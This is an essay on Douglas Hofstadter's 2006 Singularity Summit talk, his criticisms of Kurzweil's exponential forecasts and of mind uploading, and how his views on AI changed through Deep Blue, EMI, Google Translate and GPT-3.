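# Douglas Hofstadter's 2006 Singularity Summit Talk and His Later Views on AI

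## The singularity debate up to the 2006 Stanford summit

On 13 May 2006 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a talk called "Trying to Muse Rationally about the Singularity Scenario" at the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day meeting at Stanford University about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He spoke second, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known advocate. Hofstadter doubted Kurzweil's dates and his account of how people would move their minds into computers, but he asked other scientists to take the underlying questions seriously. People still discuss the talk partly because Hofstadter said publicly in 2023 that he had changed his mind about AI. At the time, large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, were improving fast.

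Hofstadter, a professor at Indiana University, made his name with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize. The book is about how a self could arise from parts that have no self, and its central model is the self-referring sentence that the logician Kurt Gödel built inside arithmetic. Hofstadter's research was on analogy, which he regards as the core of thinking. He and his students wrote programs that worked on tiny puzzles, such as what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. He also believed that minds are physical and could in principle be built from something other than neurons, so he could not give Kurzweil the easiest reply, that no machine could ever think.

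### Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

The summit organisers' programme defined the singularity as an "event horizon" in technological development, beyond which our models of the future become unreliable. An attendee copied out the wording in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006). The organisers proposed superintelligence as the cause, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom.

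The mechanism goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that someone would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

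Good's argument shows that a second, better machine can follow the first, but not that later gains stay large. If each redesign yielded half the improvement of the one before, even an endless series of redesigns would add up to only twice the first improvement, and there would be no intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's later attempt to treat Good's thesis formally, identifies the size of these later gains as the key issue and calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

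Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern name. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The word "singularity" was older, as the mathematician Stan Ulam had recalled John von Neumann using it in a conversation about accelerating progress. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential part of the idea.

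Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came, which few later advocates did. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. The world would have some very powerful computers but no singularity.

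### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor of pattern-recognition machines, including a device that reads print aloud to blind people. His argument relies less than Good's on machines redesigning themselves and more on trend lines. He set it out in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the months before the summit he repeated it in an interview with Ubiquity (2006), an online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, and in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for *The Futurist*.

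Kurzweil's argument starts with computing. He told Ubiquity that the power of information technology for a given price doubles every year and will grow by a factor of a billion in 25 years. (Twenty-five doublings make only about 34 million and a billion takes thirty, so his figure requires the doubling time to shrink, which he believes it does.) He answered the objection that exponential growth always hits a ceiling by saying that each method does, but another then replaces it. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum, and then transistors took over. By his count, the integrated circuit was the fifth such method, and three-dimensional molecular circuits would come next. His general thesis, the law of accelerating returns, is that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next.

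Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to technology as a whole. In *Reinventing humanity*, he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the speed of the year 2000. If each decade is counted at the speed it reaches by its end, from twice the speed of 2000 in the first decade to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years. By the same method, the entire twentieth century comes to about 20 years. These figures depend on the premise that "progress" has a single measurable speed that doubles every decade. Kurzweil also wrote that growth turns explosive beyond "the knee of the curve", an image that Hofstadter disputed at the summit.

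Kurzweil's case goes beyond curve-fitting because he also explains why experts disagree with him. They assume that their work will continue at its current slow pace. He described a debate with a scientist who had needed 18 months to model one ion channel in a neuron, counted the remaining channels, and estimated that the work would take a century. As a counterexample, Kurzweil cited gene sequencing, which took 15 years for HIV but 31 days for the SARS virus. At the summit he made the same point with the human genome project. Dick Lepre, who was in the audience, recalled on Daily Kos that Kurzweil had described the project as 1 per cent finished halfway through its fifteen years, with the other 99 per cent taking five more, though Lepre warned that his numbers might be slightly off. A quantity that doubles yearly grows from 1 per cent to 100 in under seven years, so a project that is 1 per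 cent finished at its halfway point can still finish early.

Kurzweil estimated that emulating a human brain takes 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a thousand dollars' worth of computing to reach it by 2020. He expected the software to take longer, because he thought the way to get it was to reverse-engineer the brain. He said that the spatial resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled about two dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. He predicted that models of every region would exist by the mid-2020s.

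In notes on a talk Kurzweil gave that July, Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, recorded that the cerebellum simulation had a little over 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, a tiny sample of a structure with tens of billions of neurons. Kurzweil could reply that the cerebellum repeats one simple circuit, and he made a similar argument about the whole brain. He argued that the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once the repetition is compressed, so the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain looks. This is a good argument that the genetic instructions are short, but a weaker one about how long scientists will need to understand them, since short instructions can direct a very long process of growth and learning.

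Kurzweil predicted that hardware and software together would enable a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and he had a bet on the date. A machine passes this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, if judges who converse with it by text cannot reliably tell it from a human. Kurzweil expected progress to speed up after that, because a machine with human-level pattern recognition would still have the existing advantages of computers. It would remember accurately, think faster and pass new skills to other machines at electronic speed. Its power would also keep doubling every year, while biological brains stayed as they are. He expected machine intelligence to exceed that of all humanity thousands of times over in the 2030s and billions of times over in the 2040s. MIT Libraries (2011), in a notice of his 2005 book, gives the book's date for the Singularity itself as 2045, and Kurzweil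 has kept that date since.

Kurzweil's choice of 2045 for the singularity is oddly loose for such a numerical argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that he ties the date to machines reaching a billion times the power of all human intelligence, and asks why the events of the 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. Anyone who accepts the earlier steps of his argument should probably expect the upheaval sooner than he did.

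Kurzweil saw this as people merging with machines rather than being replaced by them. In *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote that from about 2030, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream would link neurons to one another and to computers, and people would gradually do more of their thinking with the machine part. Eventually they would move to "a software-based existence" and keep copies of themselves. This last step, usually called uploading, means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. Kurzweil conceded that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", but he held that the new intelligence should still count as human because it would come out of human civilisation and be partly based on a model of the human brain.

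### The spiritual robots symposium of April 2000

Hofstadter had been thinking about these claims for years before the summit. In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Both predicted that computers would overtake people within the coming century. On Saturday 1 April 2000 Hofstadter brought both men to Stanford for a public symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The announcement, which the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart (2000) passed on as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, shows why he thought the symposium was necessary. The books were "not the works of crackpots", and reviewers in leading newspapers had often praised them, yet their scenarios were "surrealistic" and often shocking.

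The other main speakers were Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by variation and selection). Hofstadter moderated, and four more people sat on the panel: the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming.

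According to an audience member who wrote up the afternoon that same month, one of the arguments was about speed. Kurzweil and Moravec expected human-level machines within decades. Holland replied that nobody had a good enough theory of intelligence, and compared the field to fusion power, where decades of money had not made up for missing theory. Koza said that in his experiments, evolving a program to imitate something like one second of human brain activity took about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, though the listener admitted to being hazy on the details. Kurzweil answered that the computation has to be done only once, because anyone can copy a program that has learned. Their exchange resembles many later arguments about the resources needed to train AI.

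The other argument was about danger. Joy feared that people would engineer lethal pathogens in basements, and he wanted scientists to give up certain lines of research. Merkle and Moravec opposed him, with support from Kurzweil. organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* records Moravec's part. Moravec compared society's defences to an immune system that develops after the first attacks. He put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because every small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense.

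Moravec also disagreed with Kurzweil about method. Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain, perhaps neuron by neuron, while Moravec wanted to build useful robots and let the market improve them, replacing a few hundred neurons at a time with whatever efficient code did the same job. By that measure, the best affordable computers of 2000 matched a guppy. He expected robots at the level of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse about ten years later, and machines that reason at the end of thirty or forty years of development. Their methods had little in common, but both men based their dates on the same curve for computing power, so the similarity of those dates is not independent confirmation.

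One attendee reported that Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel by leaving out the anti-technology movement. The listener quoted earlier corrected this, saying that Hofstadter had left out people who believe intelligence requires a biological brain. Either way, no speaker denied that machines could ever think. Holland and Koza disputed the timetable, and Joy was frightened because he believed the technology would work. Hofstadter had set up a debate among people who shared his starting point, and he could not settle it. He later wrote a paper about his reservations, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity".

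### The summit

Six years later the setting was much larger. In a post included in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, Kurzweil's publicist counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another thousand people on the waiting list.

Sources differ on whose event it was. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as the host, with six co-sponsors, including Kurzweil's website, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that employed Yudkowsky. When Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the Institute the principal driving force, the Institute's director, Tyler Emerson, replied that this was only partly accurate and that Stanford was running the event. However, the Institute is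 now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its own page, *Singularity Summit*, lists MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Most likely, Stanford provided the venue and its name, while the Institute and Kurzweil did most to make the event happen. Hofstadter was therefore a guest at a meeting whose sponsors had a stake in the idea he had come to question.

The stated aim was still open discussion. Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program said that some people wanted to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous, and that he wanted a range of thinkers on stage. Kurzweil and Hofstadter were followed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the novelist Cory Doctorow, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Max More, Christine Peterson, John Smart, Yudkowsky and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

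Bostrom counted superintelligence among existential risks, which he defined as events that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. In IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he listed "badly programmed superintelligence" beside nuclear war and engineered disease, and called above all for more research, since nobody yet knew what would help. He had once put the total risk at 25 per cent, a figure he described as more or less out of a hat.

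Yudkowsky spoke about an AI that could rewrite its own source code to produce successively better versions of itself, a software form of Good's intelligence explosion. He had told a newspaper beforehand, in a preview that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, that the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right, and very, very bad" otherwise. He aimed to work out in advance how to make such a system "friendly".

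McKibben, who appeared from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image, argued for restraint and against the wish to live forever. In *Passing On*, a Creative Nonfiction essay adapted from his book *Enough*, he argues that meaning and transience are inseparable, so immortality would take away what makes a human life worth having.

Thrun said little about the future. He described Stanley, his Stanford team's driverless car, which had won a 132-mile desert race in 2005. In the previous year's race, no entrant had got even a tenth of the way. Thrun presented Stanley as the current state of the art in AI, according to the blogger at Science and Reason, who thought Thrun might well be right.

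Three days before the meeting, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that none of the speakers' statements suggested a case for government regulation of intelligent machines. Kurzweil thought a greater intelligence would get round any safeguard devised by a lesser one, Yudkowsky had a low opinion of regulators, and McKibben wanted a ban, which Hibbard considered shameful and politically impossible. Hibbard's best hope for a speaker who would support regulation was Bostrom. The transcript supports Hibbard's complaint, since Bostrom recommended new institutions, disease surveillance and research on friendly AI, but not rules for those who build it. The sociologist James Hughes, whom Hibbard had proposed as the missing speaker, was on the programme the following year.

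The audience was less enthusiastic than the list of sponsors might suggest. Lepre, writing on Daily Kos, was "stunned" by how many speakers and listeners expected disaster, and a blogger who covered the day live noted that the most conservative views got the loudest applause. Both men favoured the new technologies and were complaining about the reaction, which makes their accounts of it more believable.

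Hofstadter did not fit into any of the camps. Kurzweil's usual explanation for his critics, which he gave to Ubiquity in January, was that they wanted to defend the dignity of human intelligence and so searched physics, biology or Gödel's theorem for a reason why machines could never match it. Hofstadter did care about that dignity, but he had argued against this use of Gödel's theorem in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he granted that a machine could have a mind. He also didn't share McKibben's confidence about where to stop, or Yudkowsky's confidence that the right response was to start designing. The organisers had published a question for each of nine speakers, and most of the questions were about how to steer or live through the singularity, on the assumption that it would happen. Hofstadter's question, the only one about probability, was how likely it was that a network of "superminds" would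 eclipse or absorb humanity within the next few decades.

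## What Hofstadter argued in the talk

The organisers had asked Hofstadter for a probability. Listeners who wrote about his talk recorded no figure, only that he doubted dates as close as Kurzweil's. The Singularity Institute later put video and audio of the whole day online, according to the novelist Cory Doctorow, who had also spoken (Boing Boing, 2007). The written accounts of Hofstadter's talk come from a few people who attended or watched the recording, and each gives it only a sentence or two. Hofstadter explained himself at greater length in two interviews in 2007, which are good evidence of what he believed in this period but not of what he told the audience at Stanford.

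### The knee of the curve

An audience member described the mathematical part two years later in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*, a Hacker News thread started by msg (2008). In this listener's view, Hofstadter had "completely yet classily trashed" Kurzweil's talk and caught him in an elementary mistake. An exponential curve has no knee, because rescaling the axes moves the apparent bend.

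Kurzweil had written that growth turns explosive beyond the knee of the curve. Exponential growth does look that way on an ordinary graph, where the line stays near the bottom for a long time and then shoots up. If a quantity doubles every T years, its value is N(t) = N<sub>0</sub>·2<sup>t/T</sup>. Suppose the plot ends in year E, and the knee is the point, in year k, where the curve reaches 10 per cent of the height of the plot. Then 2<sup>(E−k)/T</sup> = 10, so E − k = T·log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 3.3 doublings. Neither the starting value N<sub>0</sub> nor the year in which the plot begins appears in this result, so for a given doubling time, the position of the knee depends only on the year in which the plot ends.

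With a doubling time of two years, the knee lies about 6.6 years before the right-hand edge of the plot. The same curve has its knee in 1999 when plotted to 2006 and in 2019 when plotted to 2026. So whatever the year, anyone who plots the curve up to the present will conclude that rapid growth began a few years ago. On a logarithmic scale, where steps of equal size multiply the value by the same factor, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

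Another reader in the thread thought Hofstadter was unfair, arguing that the knee is obviously where the slope reaches 1. But the location of that point depends on the units. If N counts calculations per second, the slope is 1 when the machine gains one calculation per second each year. If N counts millions of calculations per second, the slope reaches 1 almost twenty doublings later, or about forty years at the doubling time above. The point where the drawn line bends most sharply, where the slope is about 0.7, also depends on the units. Someone else suggested choosing units that are meaningful to you and keeping the knee they produce. That works better, but it amounts to admitting that the knee comes from what people care about, not from the curve itself.

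Kurzweil had already made much the same admission. Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who sat on Hofstadter's panel in 2000, had written an essay criticising Kurzweil's use of exponential growth. Ten days before the summit, Kurzweil (2006) agreed in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that growth is smooth and that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". But he argued that the same number of doublings can have very different consequences. In his example, the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled yearly from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million in the same number of doublings and changed the world.

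This is a sensible reply, and it changes what Kurzweil has to prove. Suppose the consequences become large at some level N*. The curve reaches that level after T·log<sub>2</sub>(N*/N<sub>0</sub>) years. Past data can give T and N<sub>0</sub> but not N*, which needs a separate argument. People know roughly where the Arpanet's threshold was because the network has already passed it, but nobody could have worked out the figure of 10 million nodes from the growth rate beforehand.

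For AI, Kurzweil did offer such an argument. He told Kelly that four different ways of estimating the computation in a human brain all gave between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and that he used the higher figure to be conservative. If computing power doubles every year, that hundredfold range shifts the date by less than seven years, and even a thousandfold error would shift it by only about ten. His hardware dates therefore change little even if he is badly wrong about the brain, and the missing knee doesn't affect them. The argument's weakness is its assumption that computing power is the right quantity to track. A machine as fast as a brain would not transform much without a suitable program. Kurzweil relied on reverse-engineering the brain to provide that program, but scanners and simulations could improve exponentially for twenty years without anyone understanding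 what they show.

So Hofstadter was right about the knee, and this matters because the picture suggests that the present moment is special. His point weakens that impression much more than it weakens the forecast itself. A stronger objection to the forecast is that technological change might follow an S-curve, which begins like an exponential and later levels off. Roger Elmore attributed this objection to Hofstadter in Documenting the Coming Singularity's *A Different Take on Futurism* (2010), but did not tie it to the talk.

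An exponential and an S-curve are hard to distinguish from early data. On the standard (logistic) S-curve, a quantity that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling is only 1 per cent below the exponential, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 10 per cent below. Measurements of technology are rarely good enough to show such a gap. Kurzweil answered that a new method takes over whenever an old one levels off, and he accepted in the letter to Kelly that a forecaster must check that the next methods exist and "will not saturate". The argument then depends on the particular technologies.

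### Uploading and the hope of escaping death

A blogger who attended the summit wrote the next day, in steve.blog's *Short Attention Span Theater*, that Hofstadter used original cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction about uploading. The blogger did not describe the cartoons, so the post does not show how Hofstadter used them to make his argument.

Hofstadter explained his objections to uploading in a September 2007 interview with two Israeli interviewers, published as *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008). They asked whether software running on an electronic brain would be the same "I". His own views made it hard for him to say no. Earlier in the conversation he had told them that a soul, his word for first-person existence, is a pattern, and that wherever the pattern exists in fine enough detail, it is the soul itself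 and not a "mere simulation". He had also published a version of the idea in *The Mind's I*, a 1981 anthology he edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", a huge book holds the details of the brain, and a person working through its pages acts as the processor.

Hofstadter was bothered by the way Kurzweil proposed to get there. Trillions of tiny robots would swarm through the brain's blood vessels and report its wiring, and a general program for simulating neurons would run on the resulting data. Nobody would need to understand how the mind works. Hofstadter found it ironic that this vision bypassed both cognitive science and AI.

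That is a fair description of uploading, but it is less fair to Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence, which did depend on researchers understanding the brain region by region. Copying without understanding is also possible in some cases. A person can copy a compact disc without knowing any music, because engineers already know that the pits in the disc hold everything that matters. Nobody had comparable knowledge about neurons. Without understanding the brain, a person cannot tell which details are safe to leave out, so some of the science that Kurzweil's robots were supposed to make unnecessary would have to come first.

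Hofstadter also argued that a soul by itself would go crazy, because it needs a complicated world and other souls to live among. He immediately conceded that Kurzweil had an answer, since uploaded people would have any number of virtual worlds and plenty of company. His remaining objection was a value judgement, that such a world would be "the end of humanity as we know it". Kurzweil could accept the same facts about uploading and still call the result human, and he did.

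Hofstadter made his most personal criticism in the same interview. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil was terrified of dying. Hofstadter said he was touched by the intensity of this fear, but that it seriously clouded Kurzweil's scientific objectivity. It is unclear whether he went this far at Stanford. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blog post based on the recording, lists immortality, short timescales, time travel and "hockey-sticks" (graphs with a knee) among the things Hofstadter was sceptical about, but does not mention any claim about Kurzweil's motives.

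The suspicion has some basis. Kurzweil hoped to be uploaded, and his dates were early enough that he might live to see it. He was 58 at the time of the summit and would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. But a motive is only a reason to check a forecast more carefully, because whether the doubling times are right doesn't depend on how Kurzweil feels about death. Hofstadter had a motive too, so anyone who discounts Kurzweil's forecast because he wanted it to be true should also discount Hofstadter's. He told the same interviewers that he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come anywhere near human intelligence in the past thirty years, and that he was very glad it still had a long way to go.

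### Whether scientists had answered Kurzweil

According to Psybertron, Hofstadter thought that extravagant promises made the singularity less credible, but he also worried that mainstream scientists were neither taking its core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. The attendee at Science and Reason thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

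The complaint was somewhat exaggerated. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had published a rebuttal, *One Half a Manifesto*, in Edge years earlier. Lanier criticized the reliance on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He saw no evidence that this growth was fast enough to overcome the difficulties of writing software without unforeseeable intellectual advances. He asked whether large programs are unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because software is inherently so. He wrote that this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the predictions of Kurzweil and Moravec had any credibility at all. This is a substantive argument against Kurzweil's position because it concerns software, which the trend in hardware doesn't cover.

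The profession did not shut Kurzweil out either. Two months after the Stanford meeting, he was an invited speaker at a symposium for fellows of the main American AI society. Chao and Aggarwal recorded that the title of his talk expressed confidence that a machine able to pass the Turing test would exist within a quarter of a century. A few academics had also begun to write informally about the singularity on their own web pages. In *What about the Singularity?*, on the University of Michigan's computer science site, BJK (2006) wondered whether people in 2050 would laugh at the worry, as people now laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and added "But perhaps not." In *News Archive* (November 2006), a computer-vision researcher at Imperial College London apologised for "slipping into blog mode" to say that serious scientists and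 the public should all be talking about the singularity.

An apology of that kind supports Hofstadter more than it contradicts him. Scientists could mention the singularity on a personal page or listen to an invited speech, but hardly any were testing Kurzweil's premises as part of their jobs. Hofstadter gave a plausible reason in a 2007 interview with the magazine *American Scientist*, where he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement. He said the two were smart people, but the rubbish was so finely mixed with the good ideas that it was very hard to separate them. *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn't doing everything*, a forum post, reproduces long extracts from the interview. Few researchers will spend years separating the good ideas from the bad when their colleagues might think them gullible for trying. Hofstadter was reluctant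 himself, and told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he didn't even like thinking about the scenario, which gave him the creeps.

### Possible, far off and unwelcome

Hofstadter's unease predated the summit. When he organised the 2000 symposium, Callison-Burch sent a notice, *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, to the technology site Slashdot, describing him as asking whether computers would outstrip people "intellectually and spiritually" within a few decades. Science and Reason still counted him among the singularity's "less hostile" sceptics, despite the essay he wrote soon after the symposium, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity". By 2007 he sounded more hostile. His new book, *I Am a Strange Loop*, argues that a self is a strange loop, a system that comes to represent itself. Hofstadter told *American Scientist* that when Kelly asked why the book left out the singularity,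 he replied that the subject "sort of disgusts me" and that he was writing about what a human being is now, not about science fiction.

Hofstadter made three claims against AI in these interviews, though readers could easily mistake them for one. Each claim needs different evidence.

Hofstadter thought human-level AI was possible, which follows from his view of the mind as a pattern. When he was asked in September 2007 whether it would happen, he said he couldn't be sure but supposed it eventually would.

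He also thought it was far off, though he had weaker grounds for this. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil's world of uploaded minds was "centuries, at least" away, then said that he didn't know and was no futurologist. He told *American Scientist* that human-level AI did not seem to be on the horizon, but also that in thirty years his questions about the self might be outmoded, with everyone living as software. He was partly joking, but the two remarks together leave a very wide range of possible dates. The evidence he mentioned was the programs that he and his doctoral students wrote, whose "hilariously unpredictable inflexibility" made him laugh. Those programs were good evidence that his own group's approach had a long way to go, but not much evidence about approaches that nobody had yet tried on a large scale.

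Hofstadter also thought such machines would be unwelcome. He said a world with them would be too alien for him, and he preferred one where computers were "still very very stupid", because he admired people like Chopin, Einstein and Ella Fitzgerald. He hated to think that the rigid computers of his time could even approximate what they had, and he would have lost respect for humanity if AI had reached its goal within a few decades. This is why he called his own view optimistic and Kurzweil's deeply pessimistic. Kurzweil expected researchers to understand the mind quickly, which to Hofstadter meant expecting it to be shallow.

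Hofstadter inferred that if human-level AI came soon, human minds must be shallow. The date therefore mattered to him for more than technical reasons, because an early one would have meant to him that he was wrong about people. The inference is open to doubt. Engineers might succeed early because they had enormous amounts of computing power, or because they found a way to borrow from what people had already worked out, and then their success would reveal little about how deep Chopin was.

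Hofstadter also had an objection that did not depend on any date. He complained to *American Scientist*, in a passage that Documenting the Coming Singularity quotes, that futurists never asked "Is this good?" and only wanted to go faster. He said the speakers at his Stanford symposia "didn't confront their own ideas". This was hard on Bill Joy, who had spent his part of the 2000 symposium asking the question that Hofstadter said futurists never asked. The criticism fits Moravec better, since he had told the same audience that stopping was practically impossible.

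### How listeners and readers took it

Those who wrote about Hofstadter's talk mostly liked it. The attendee at Science and Reason found it as interesting as Kurzweil's. He couldn't see much science in the ideas discussed, though he thought Kurzweil was perhaps the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun. The listener on Hacker News called Hofstadter's talk brilliant and complained only about his haircut. Doctorow, telling Boing Boing's readers about the recordings, called him "my hero". Dick Lepre, on Daily Kos, was less impressed. He named Thrun, Drexler and John Smart as the speakers besides Kurzweil who had impressed him, but didn't include Hofstadter. Kurzweil also had a chance to answer his critics, since the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* shows him closing the day with a follow-up.

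The 2007 interview drew a sharper response when it appeared in English in June 2008, perhaps because Hofstadter was more outspoken in it. Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* praised him for spotting the misanthropy beneath the cheerfulness of techno-utopian writing. A reader, Seth Finkelstein, replied that wanting to transcend human limits is not hatred of humans, and that some technical people don't regard the present human condition as the highest state there is. On Hacker News, one reader agreed that fear of death had made Kurzweil more of a priest than a scientist. Another answered that fearing death is perfectly rational, and that Kurzweil's plan for escaping it, however optimistic, was at least conceivable.

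An anonymous reader of Documenting the Coming Singularity objected to the demand that people ask whether all this is good. The reader wrote that nobody could have answered "Are cars good?" a hundred and fifty years ago, and that even now the answer is both yes and no. Kurzweil had at least stated his assumption that the technology would improve billions of lives. The comparison is a better argument against demanding a verdict in advance than against asking the question, because people who had thought early about what cars would do to cities and air might have built cars and cities differently.

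The most probing criticism came from the Hacker News reader who opened the discussion in msg's thread. This reader pointed out that Hofstadter wanted to protect animals and other partly conscious beings but showed no such sympathy for possible AIs, and even celebrated slow progress in computing. The criticism deserves an answer because it follows from his own principles. He had stopped eating animals of any kind while writing *I Am a Strange Loop* because he would rather err on the side of generosity, and on his account a machine that held a human pattern in enough detail would have a soul. He could still hope that nobody would build such a machine, but it would be inconsistent for him to be indifferent to one that existed.

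## How Hofstadter's view changed after large language models

Hofstadter's alarm about AI began well before LLMs. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he predicted that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone, because a program that good would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. It could only play chess, but it defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves.

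At first Hofstadter changed his view of chess but not of minds. He wrote in a 2002 essay that people had learned from Deep Blue that chess is more mechanical than they had realised, as they had learned about calculation from earlier machines. That may well be true of chess, but if people can say the same about every skill a machine acquires, nothing a machine does can count against the belief that human thought is deep. Hofstadter partly avoided this problem by committing himself in advance, writing in the same essay that he did not expect full human intelligence to come from anything with a far simpler architecture than a human brain.

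### Chopin and the Google meeting

Music worried him more than chess. He had written in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program could not compose like Chopin or Bach unless it had struggled through something like a life. The composer David Cope later wrote EMI, a program that produced new pieces in the styles of dead composers. Hofstadter played one of its mazurkas on his piano, and it sounded enough like Chopin to trouble him deeply. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, he had a pianist play one mazurka by EMI and a little-known one by Chopin, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty got it wrong. One pair of pieces is weak evidence of how well EMI composed, but the result seemed to contradict a prediction on which Hofstadter said he would have staked his life.

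Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and Hofstadter's former doctoral student, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with a meeting in May 2014 at which Hofstadter told about twenty of Google's AI researchers that he was terrified. She took her longer quotations from a later interview with him, which she says matched what he had said at the meeting. He was still very sceptical of Kurzweil, whom Google had by then hired. But he thought Kurzweil might be wrong only about the timing, and that people might notice nothing until computers were already smarter than they were. He did not want his children to be "left in the dust".

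The researchers were baffled. Several expected human-level AI within thirty years and saw nothing frightening in it. Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter feared intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, rather than that machines would turn on people. He worried that a "bag of tricks" would be enough to do what Chopin did.

He had reasoned in much the same way in 2007, which explains how he could both look down on AI programs and dread them. He thought that the cruder a program's method was, the more its success would diminish the people he admired.

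### Translation and GPT-3

Most readers of his magazine articles would have seen only his low opinion. In "The Shallowness of Google Translate", which *The Atlantic* published on 30 January 2018, he tested the program on short passages that a person understands at once. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes the first, about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars become *sa voiture* and the sentence loses its point. A translator who pictures the couple will notice this and add a word or two to show whose car is whose, but Hofstadter believed that the program pictured nothing.

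Google Translate's failure was real, but it did not establish what machines would never do. Hofstadter said he translates by calling up scenes and memories first and looking for words only afterwards. That is how one good translator works, but chess programs had already matched experts without working as they do. One of his Chinese examples was also harder than it looked. In *Don't blame Google Translate*, the sinologist Victor Mair noted that the passage's last sentence was in Literary Sinitic, the older written language, rather than Mandarin, and that he had to trick the program into translating it at all.

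In June 2022, Hofstadter published an essay in *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, describing nonsense questions that he and a friend had put to GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI had released in 2020. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter found a "mind-boggling hollowness" behind the fluent answers. He argued that most people never notice it because they ask easy questions whose answers are already in publicly available text. He was very sceptical that such a system had any consciousness, though he left open what other kinds of neural network might achieve.

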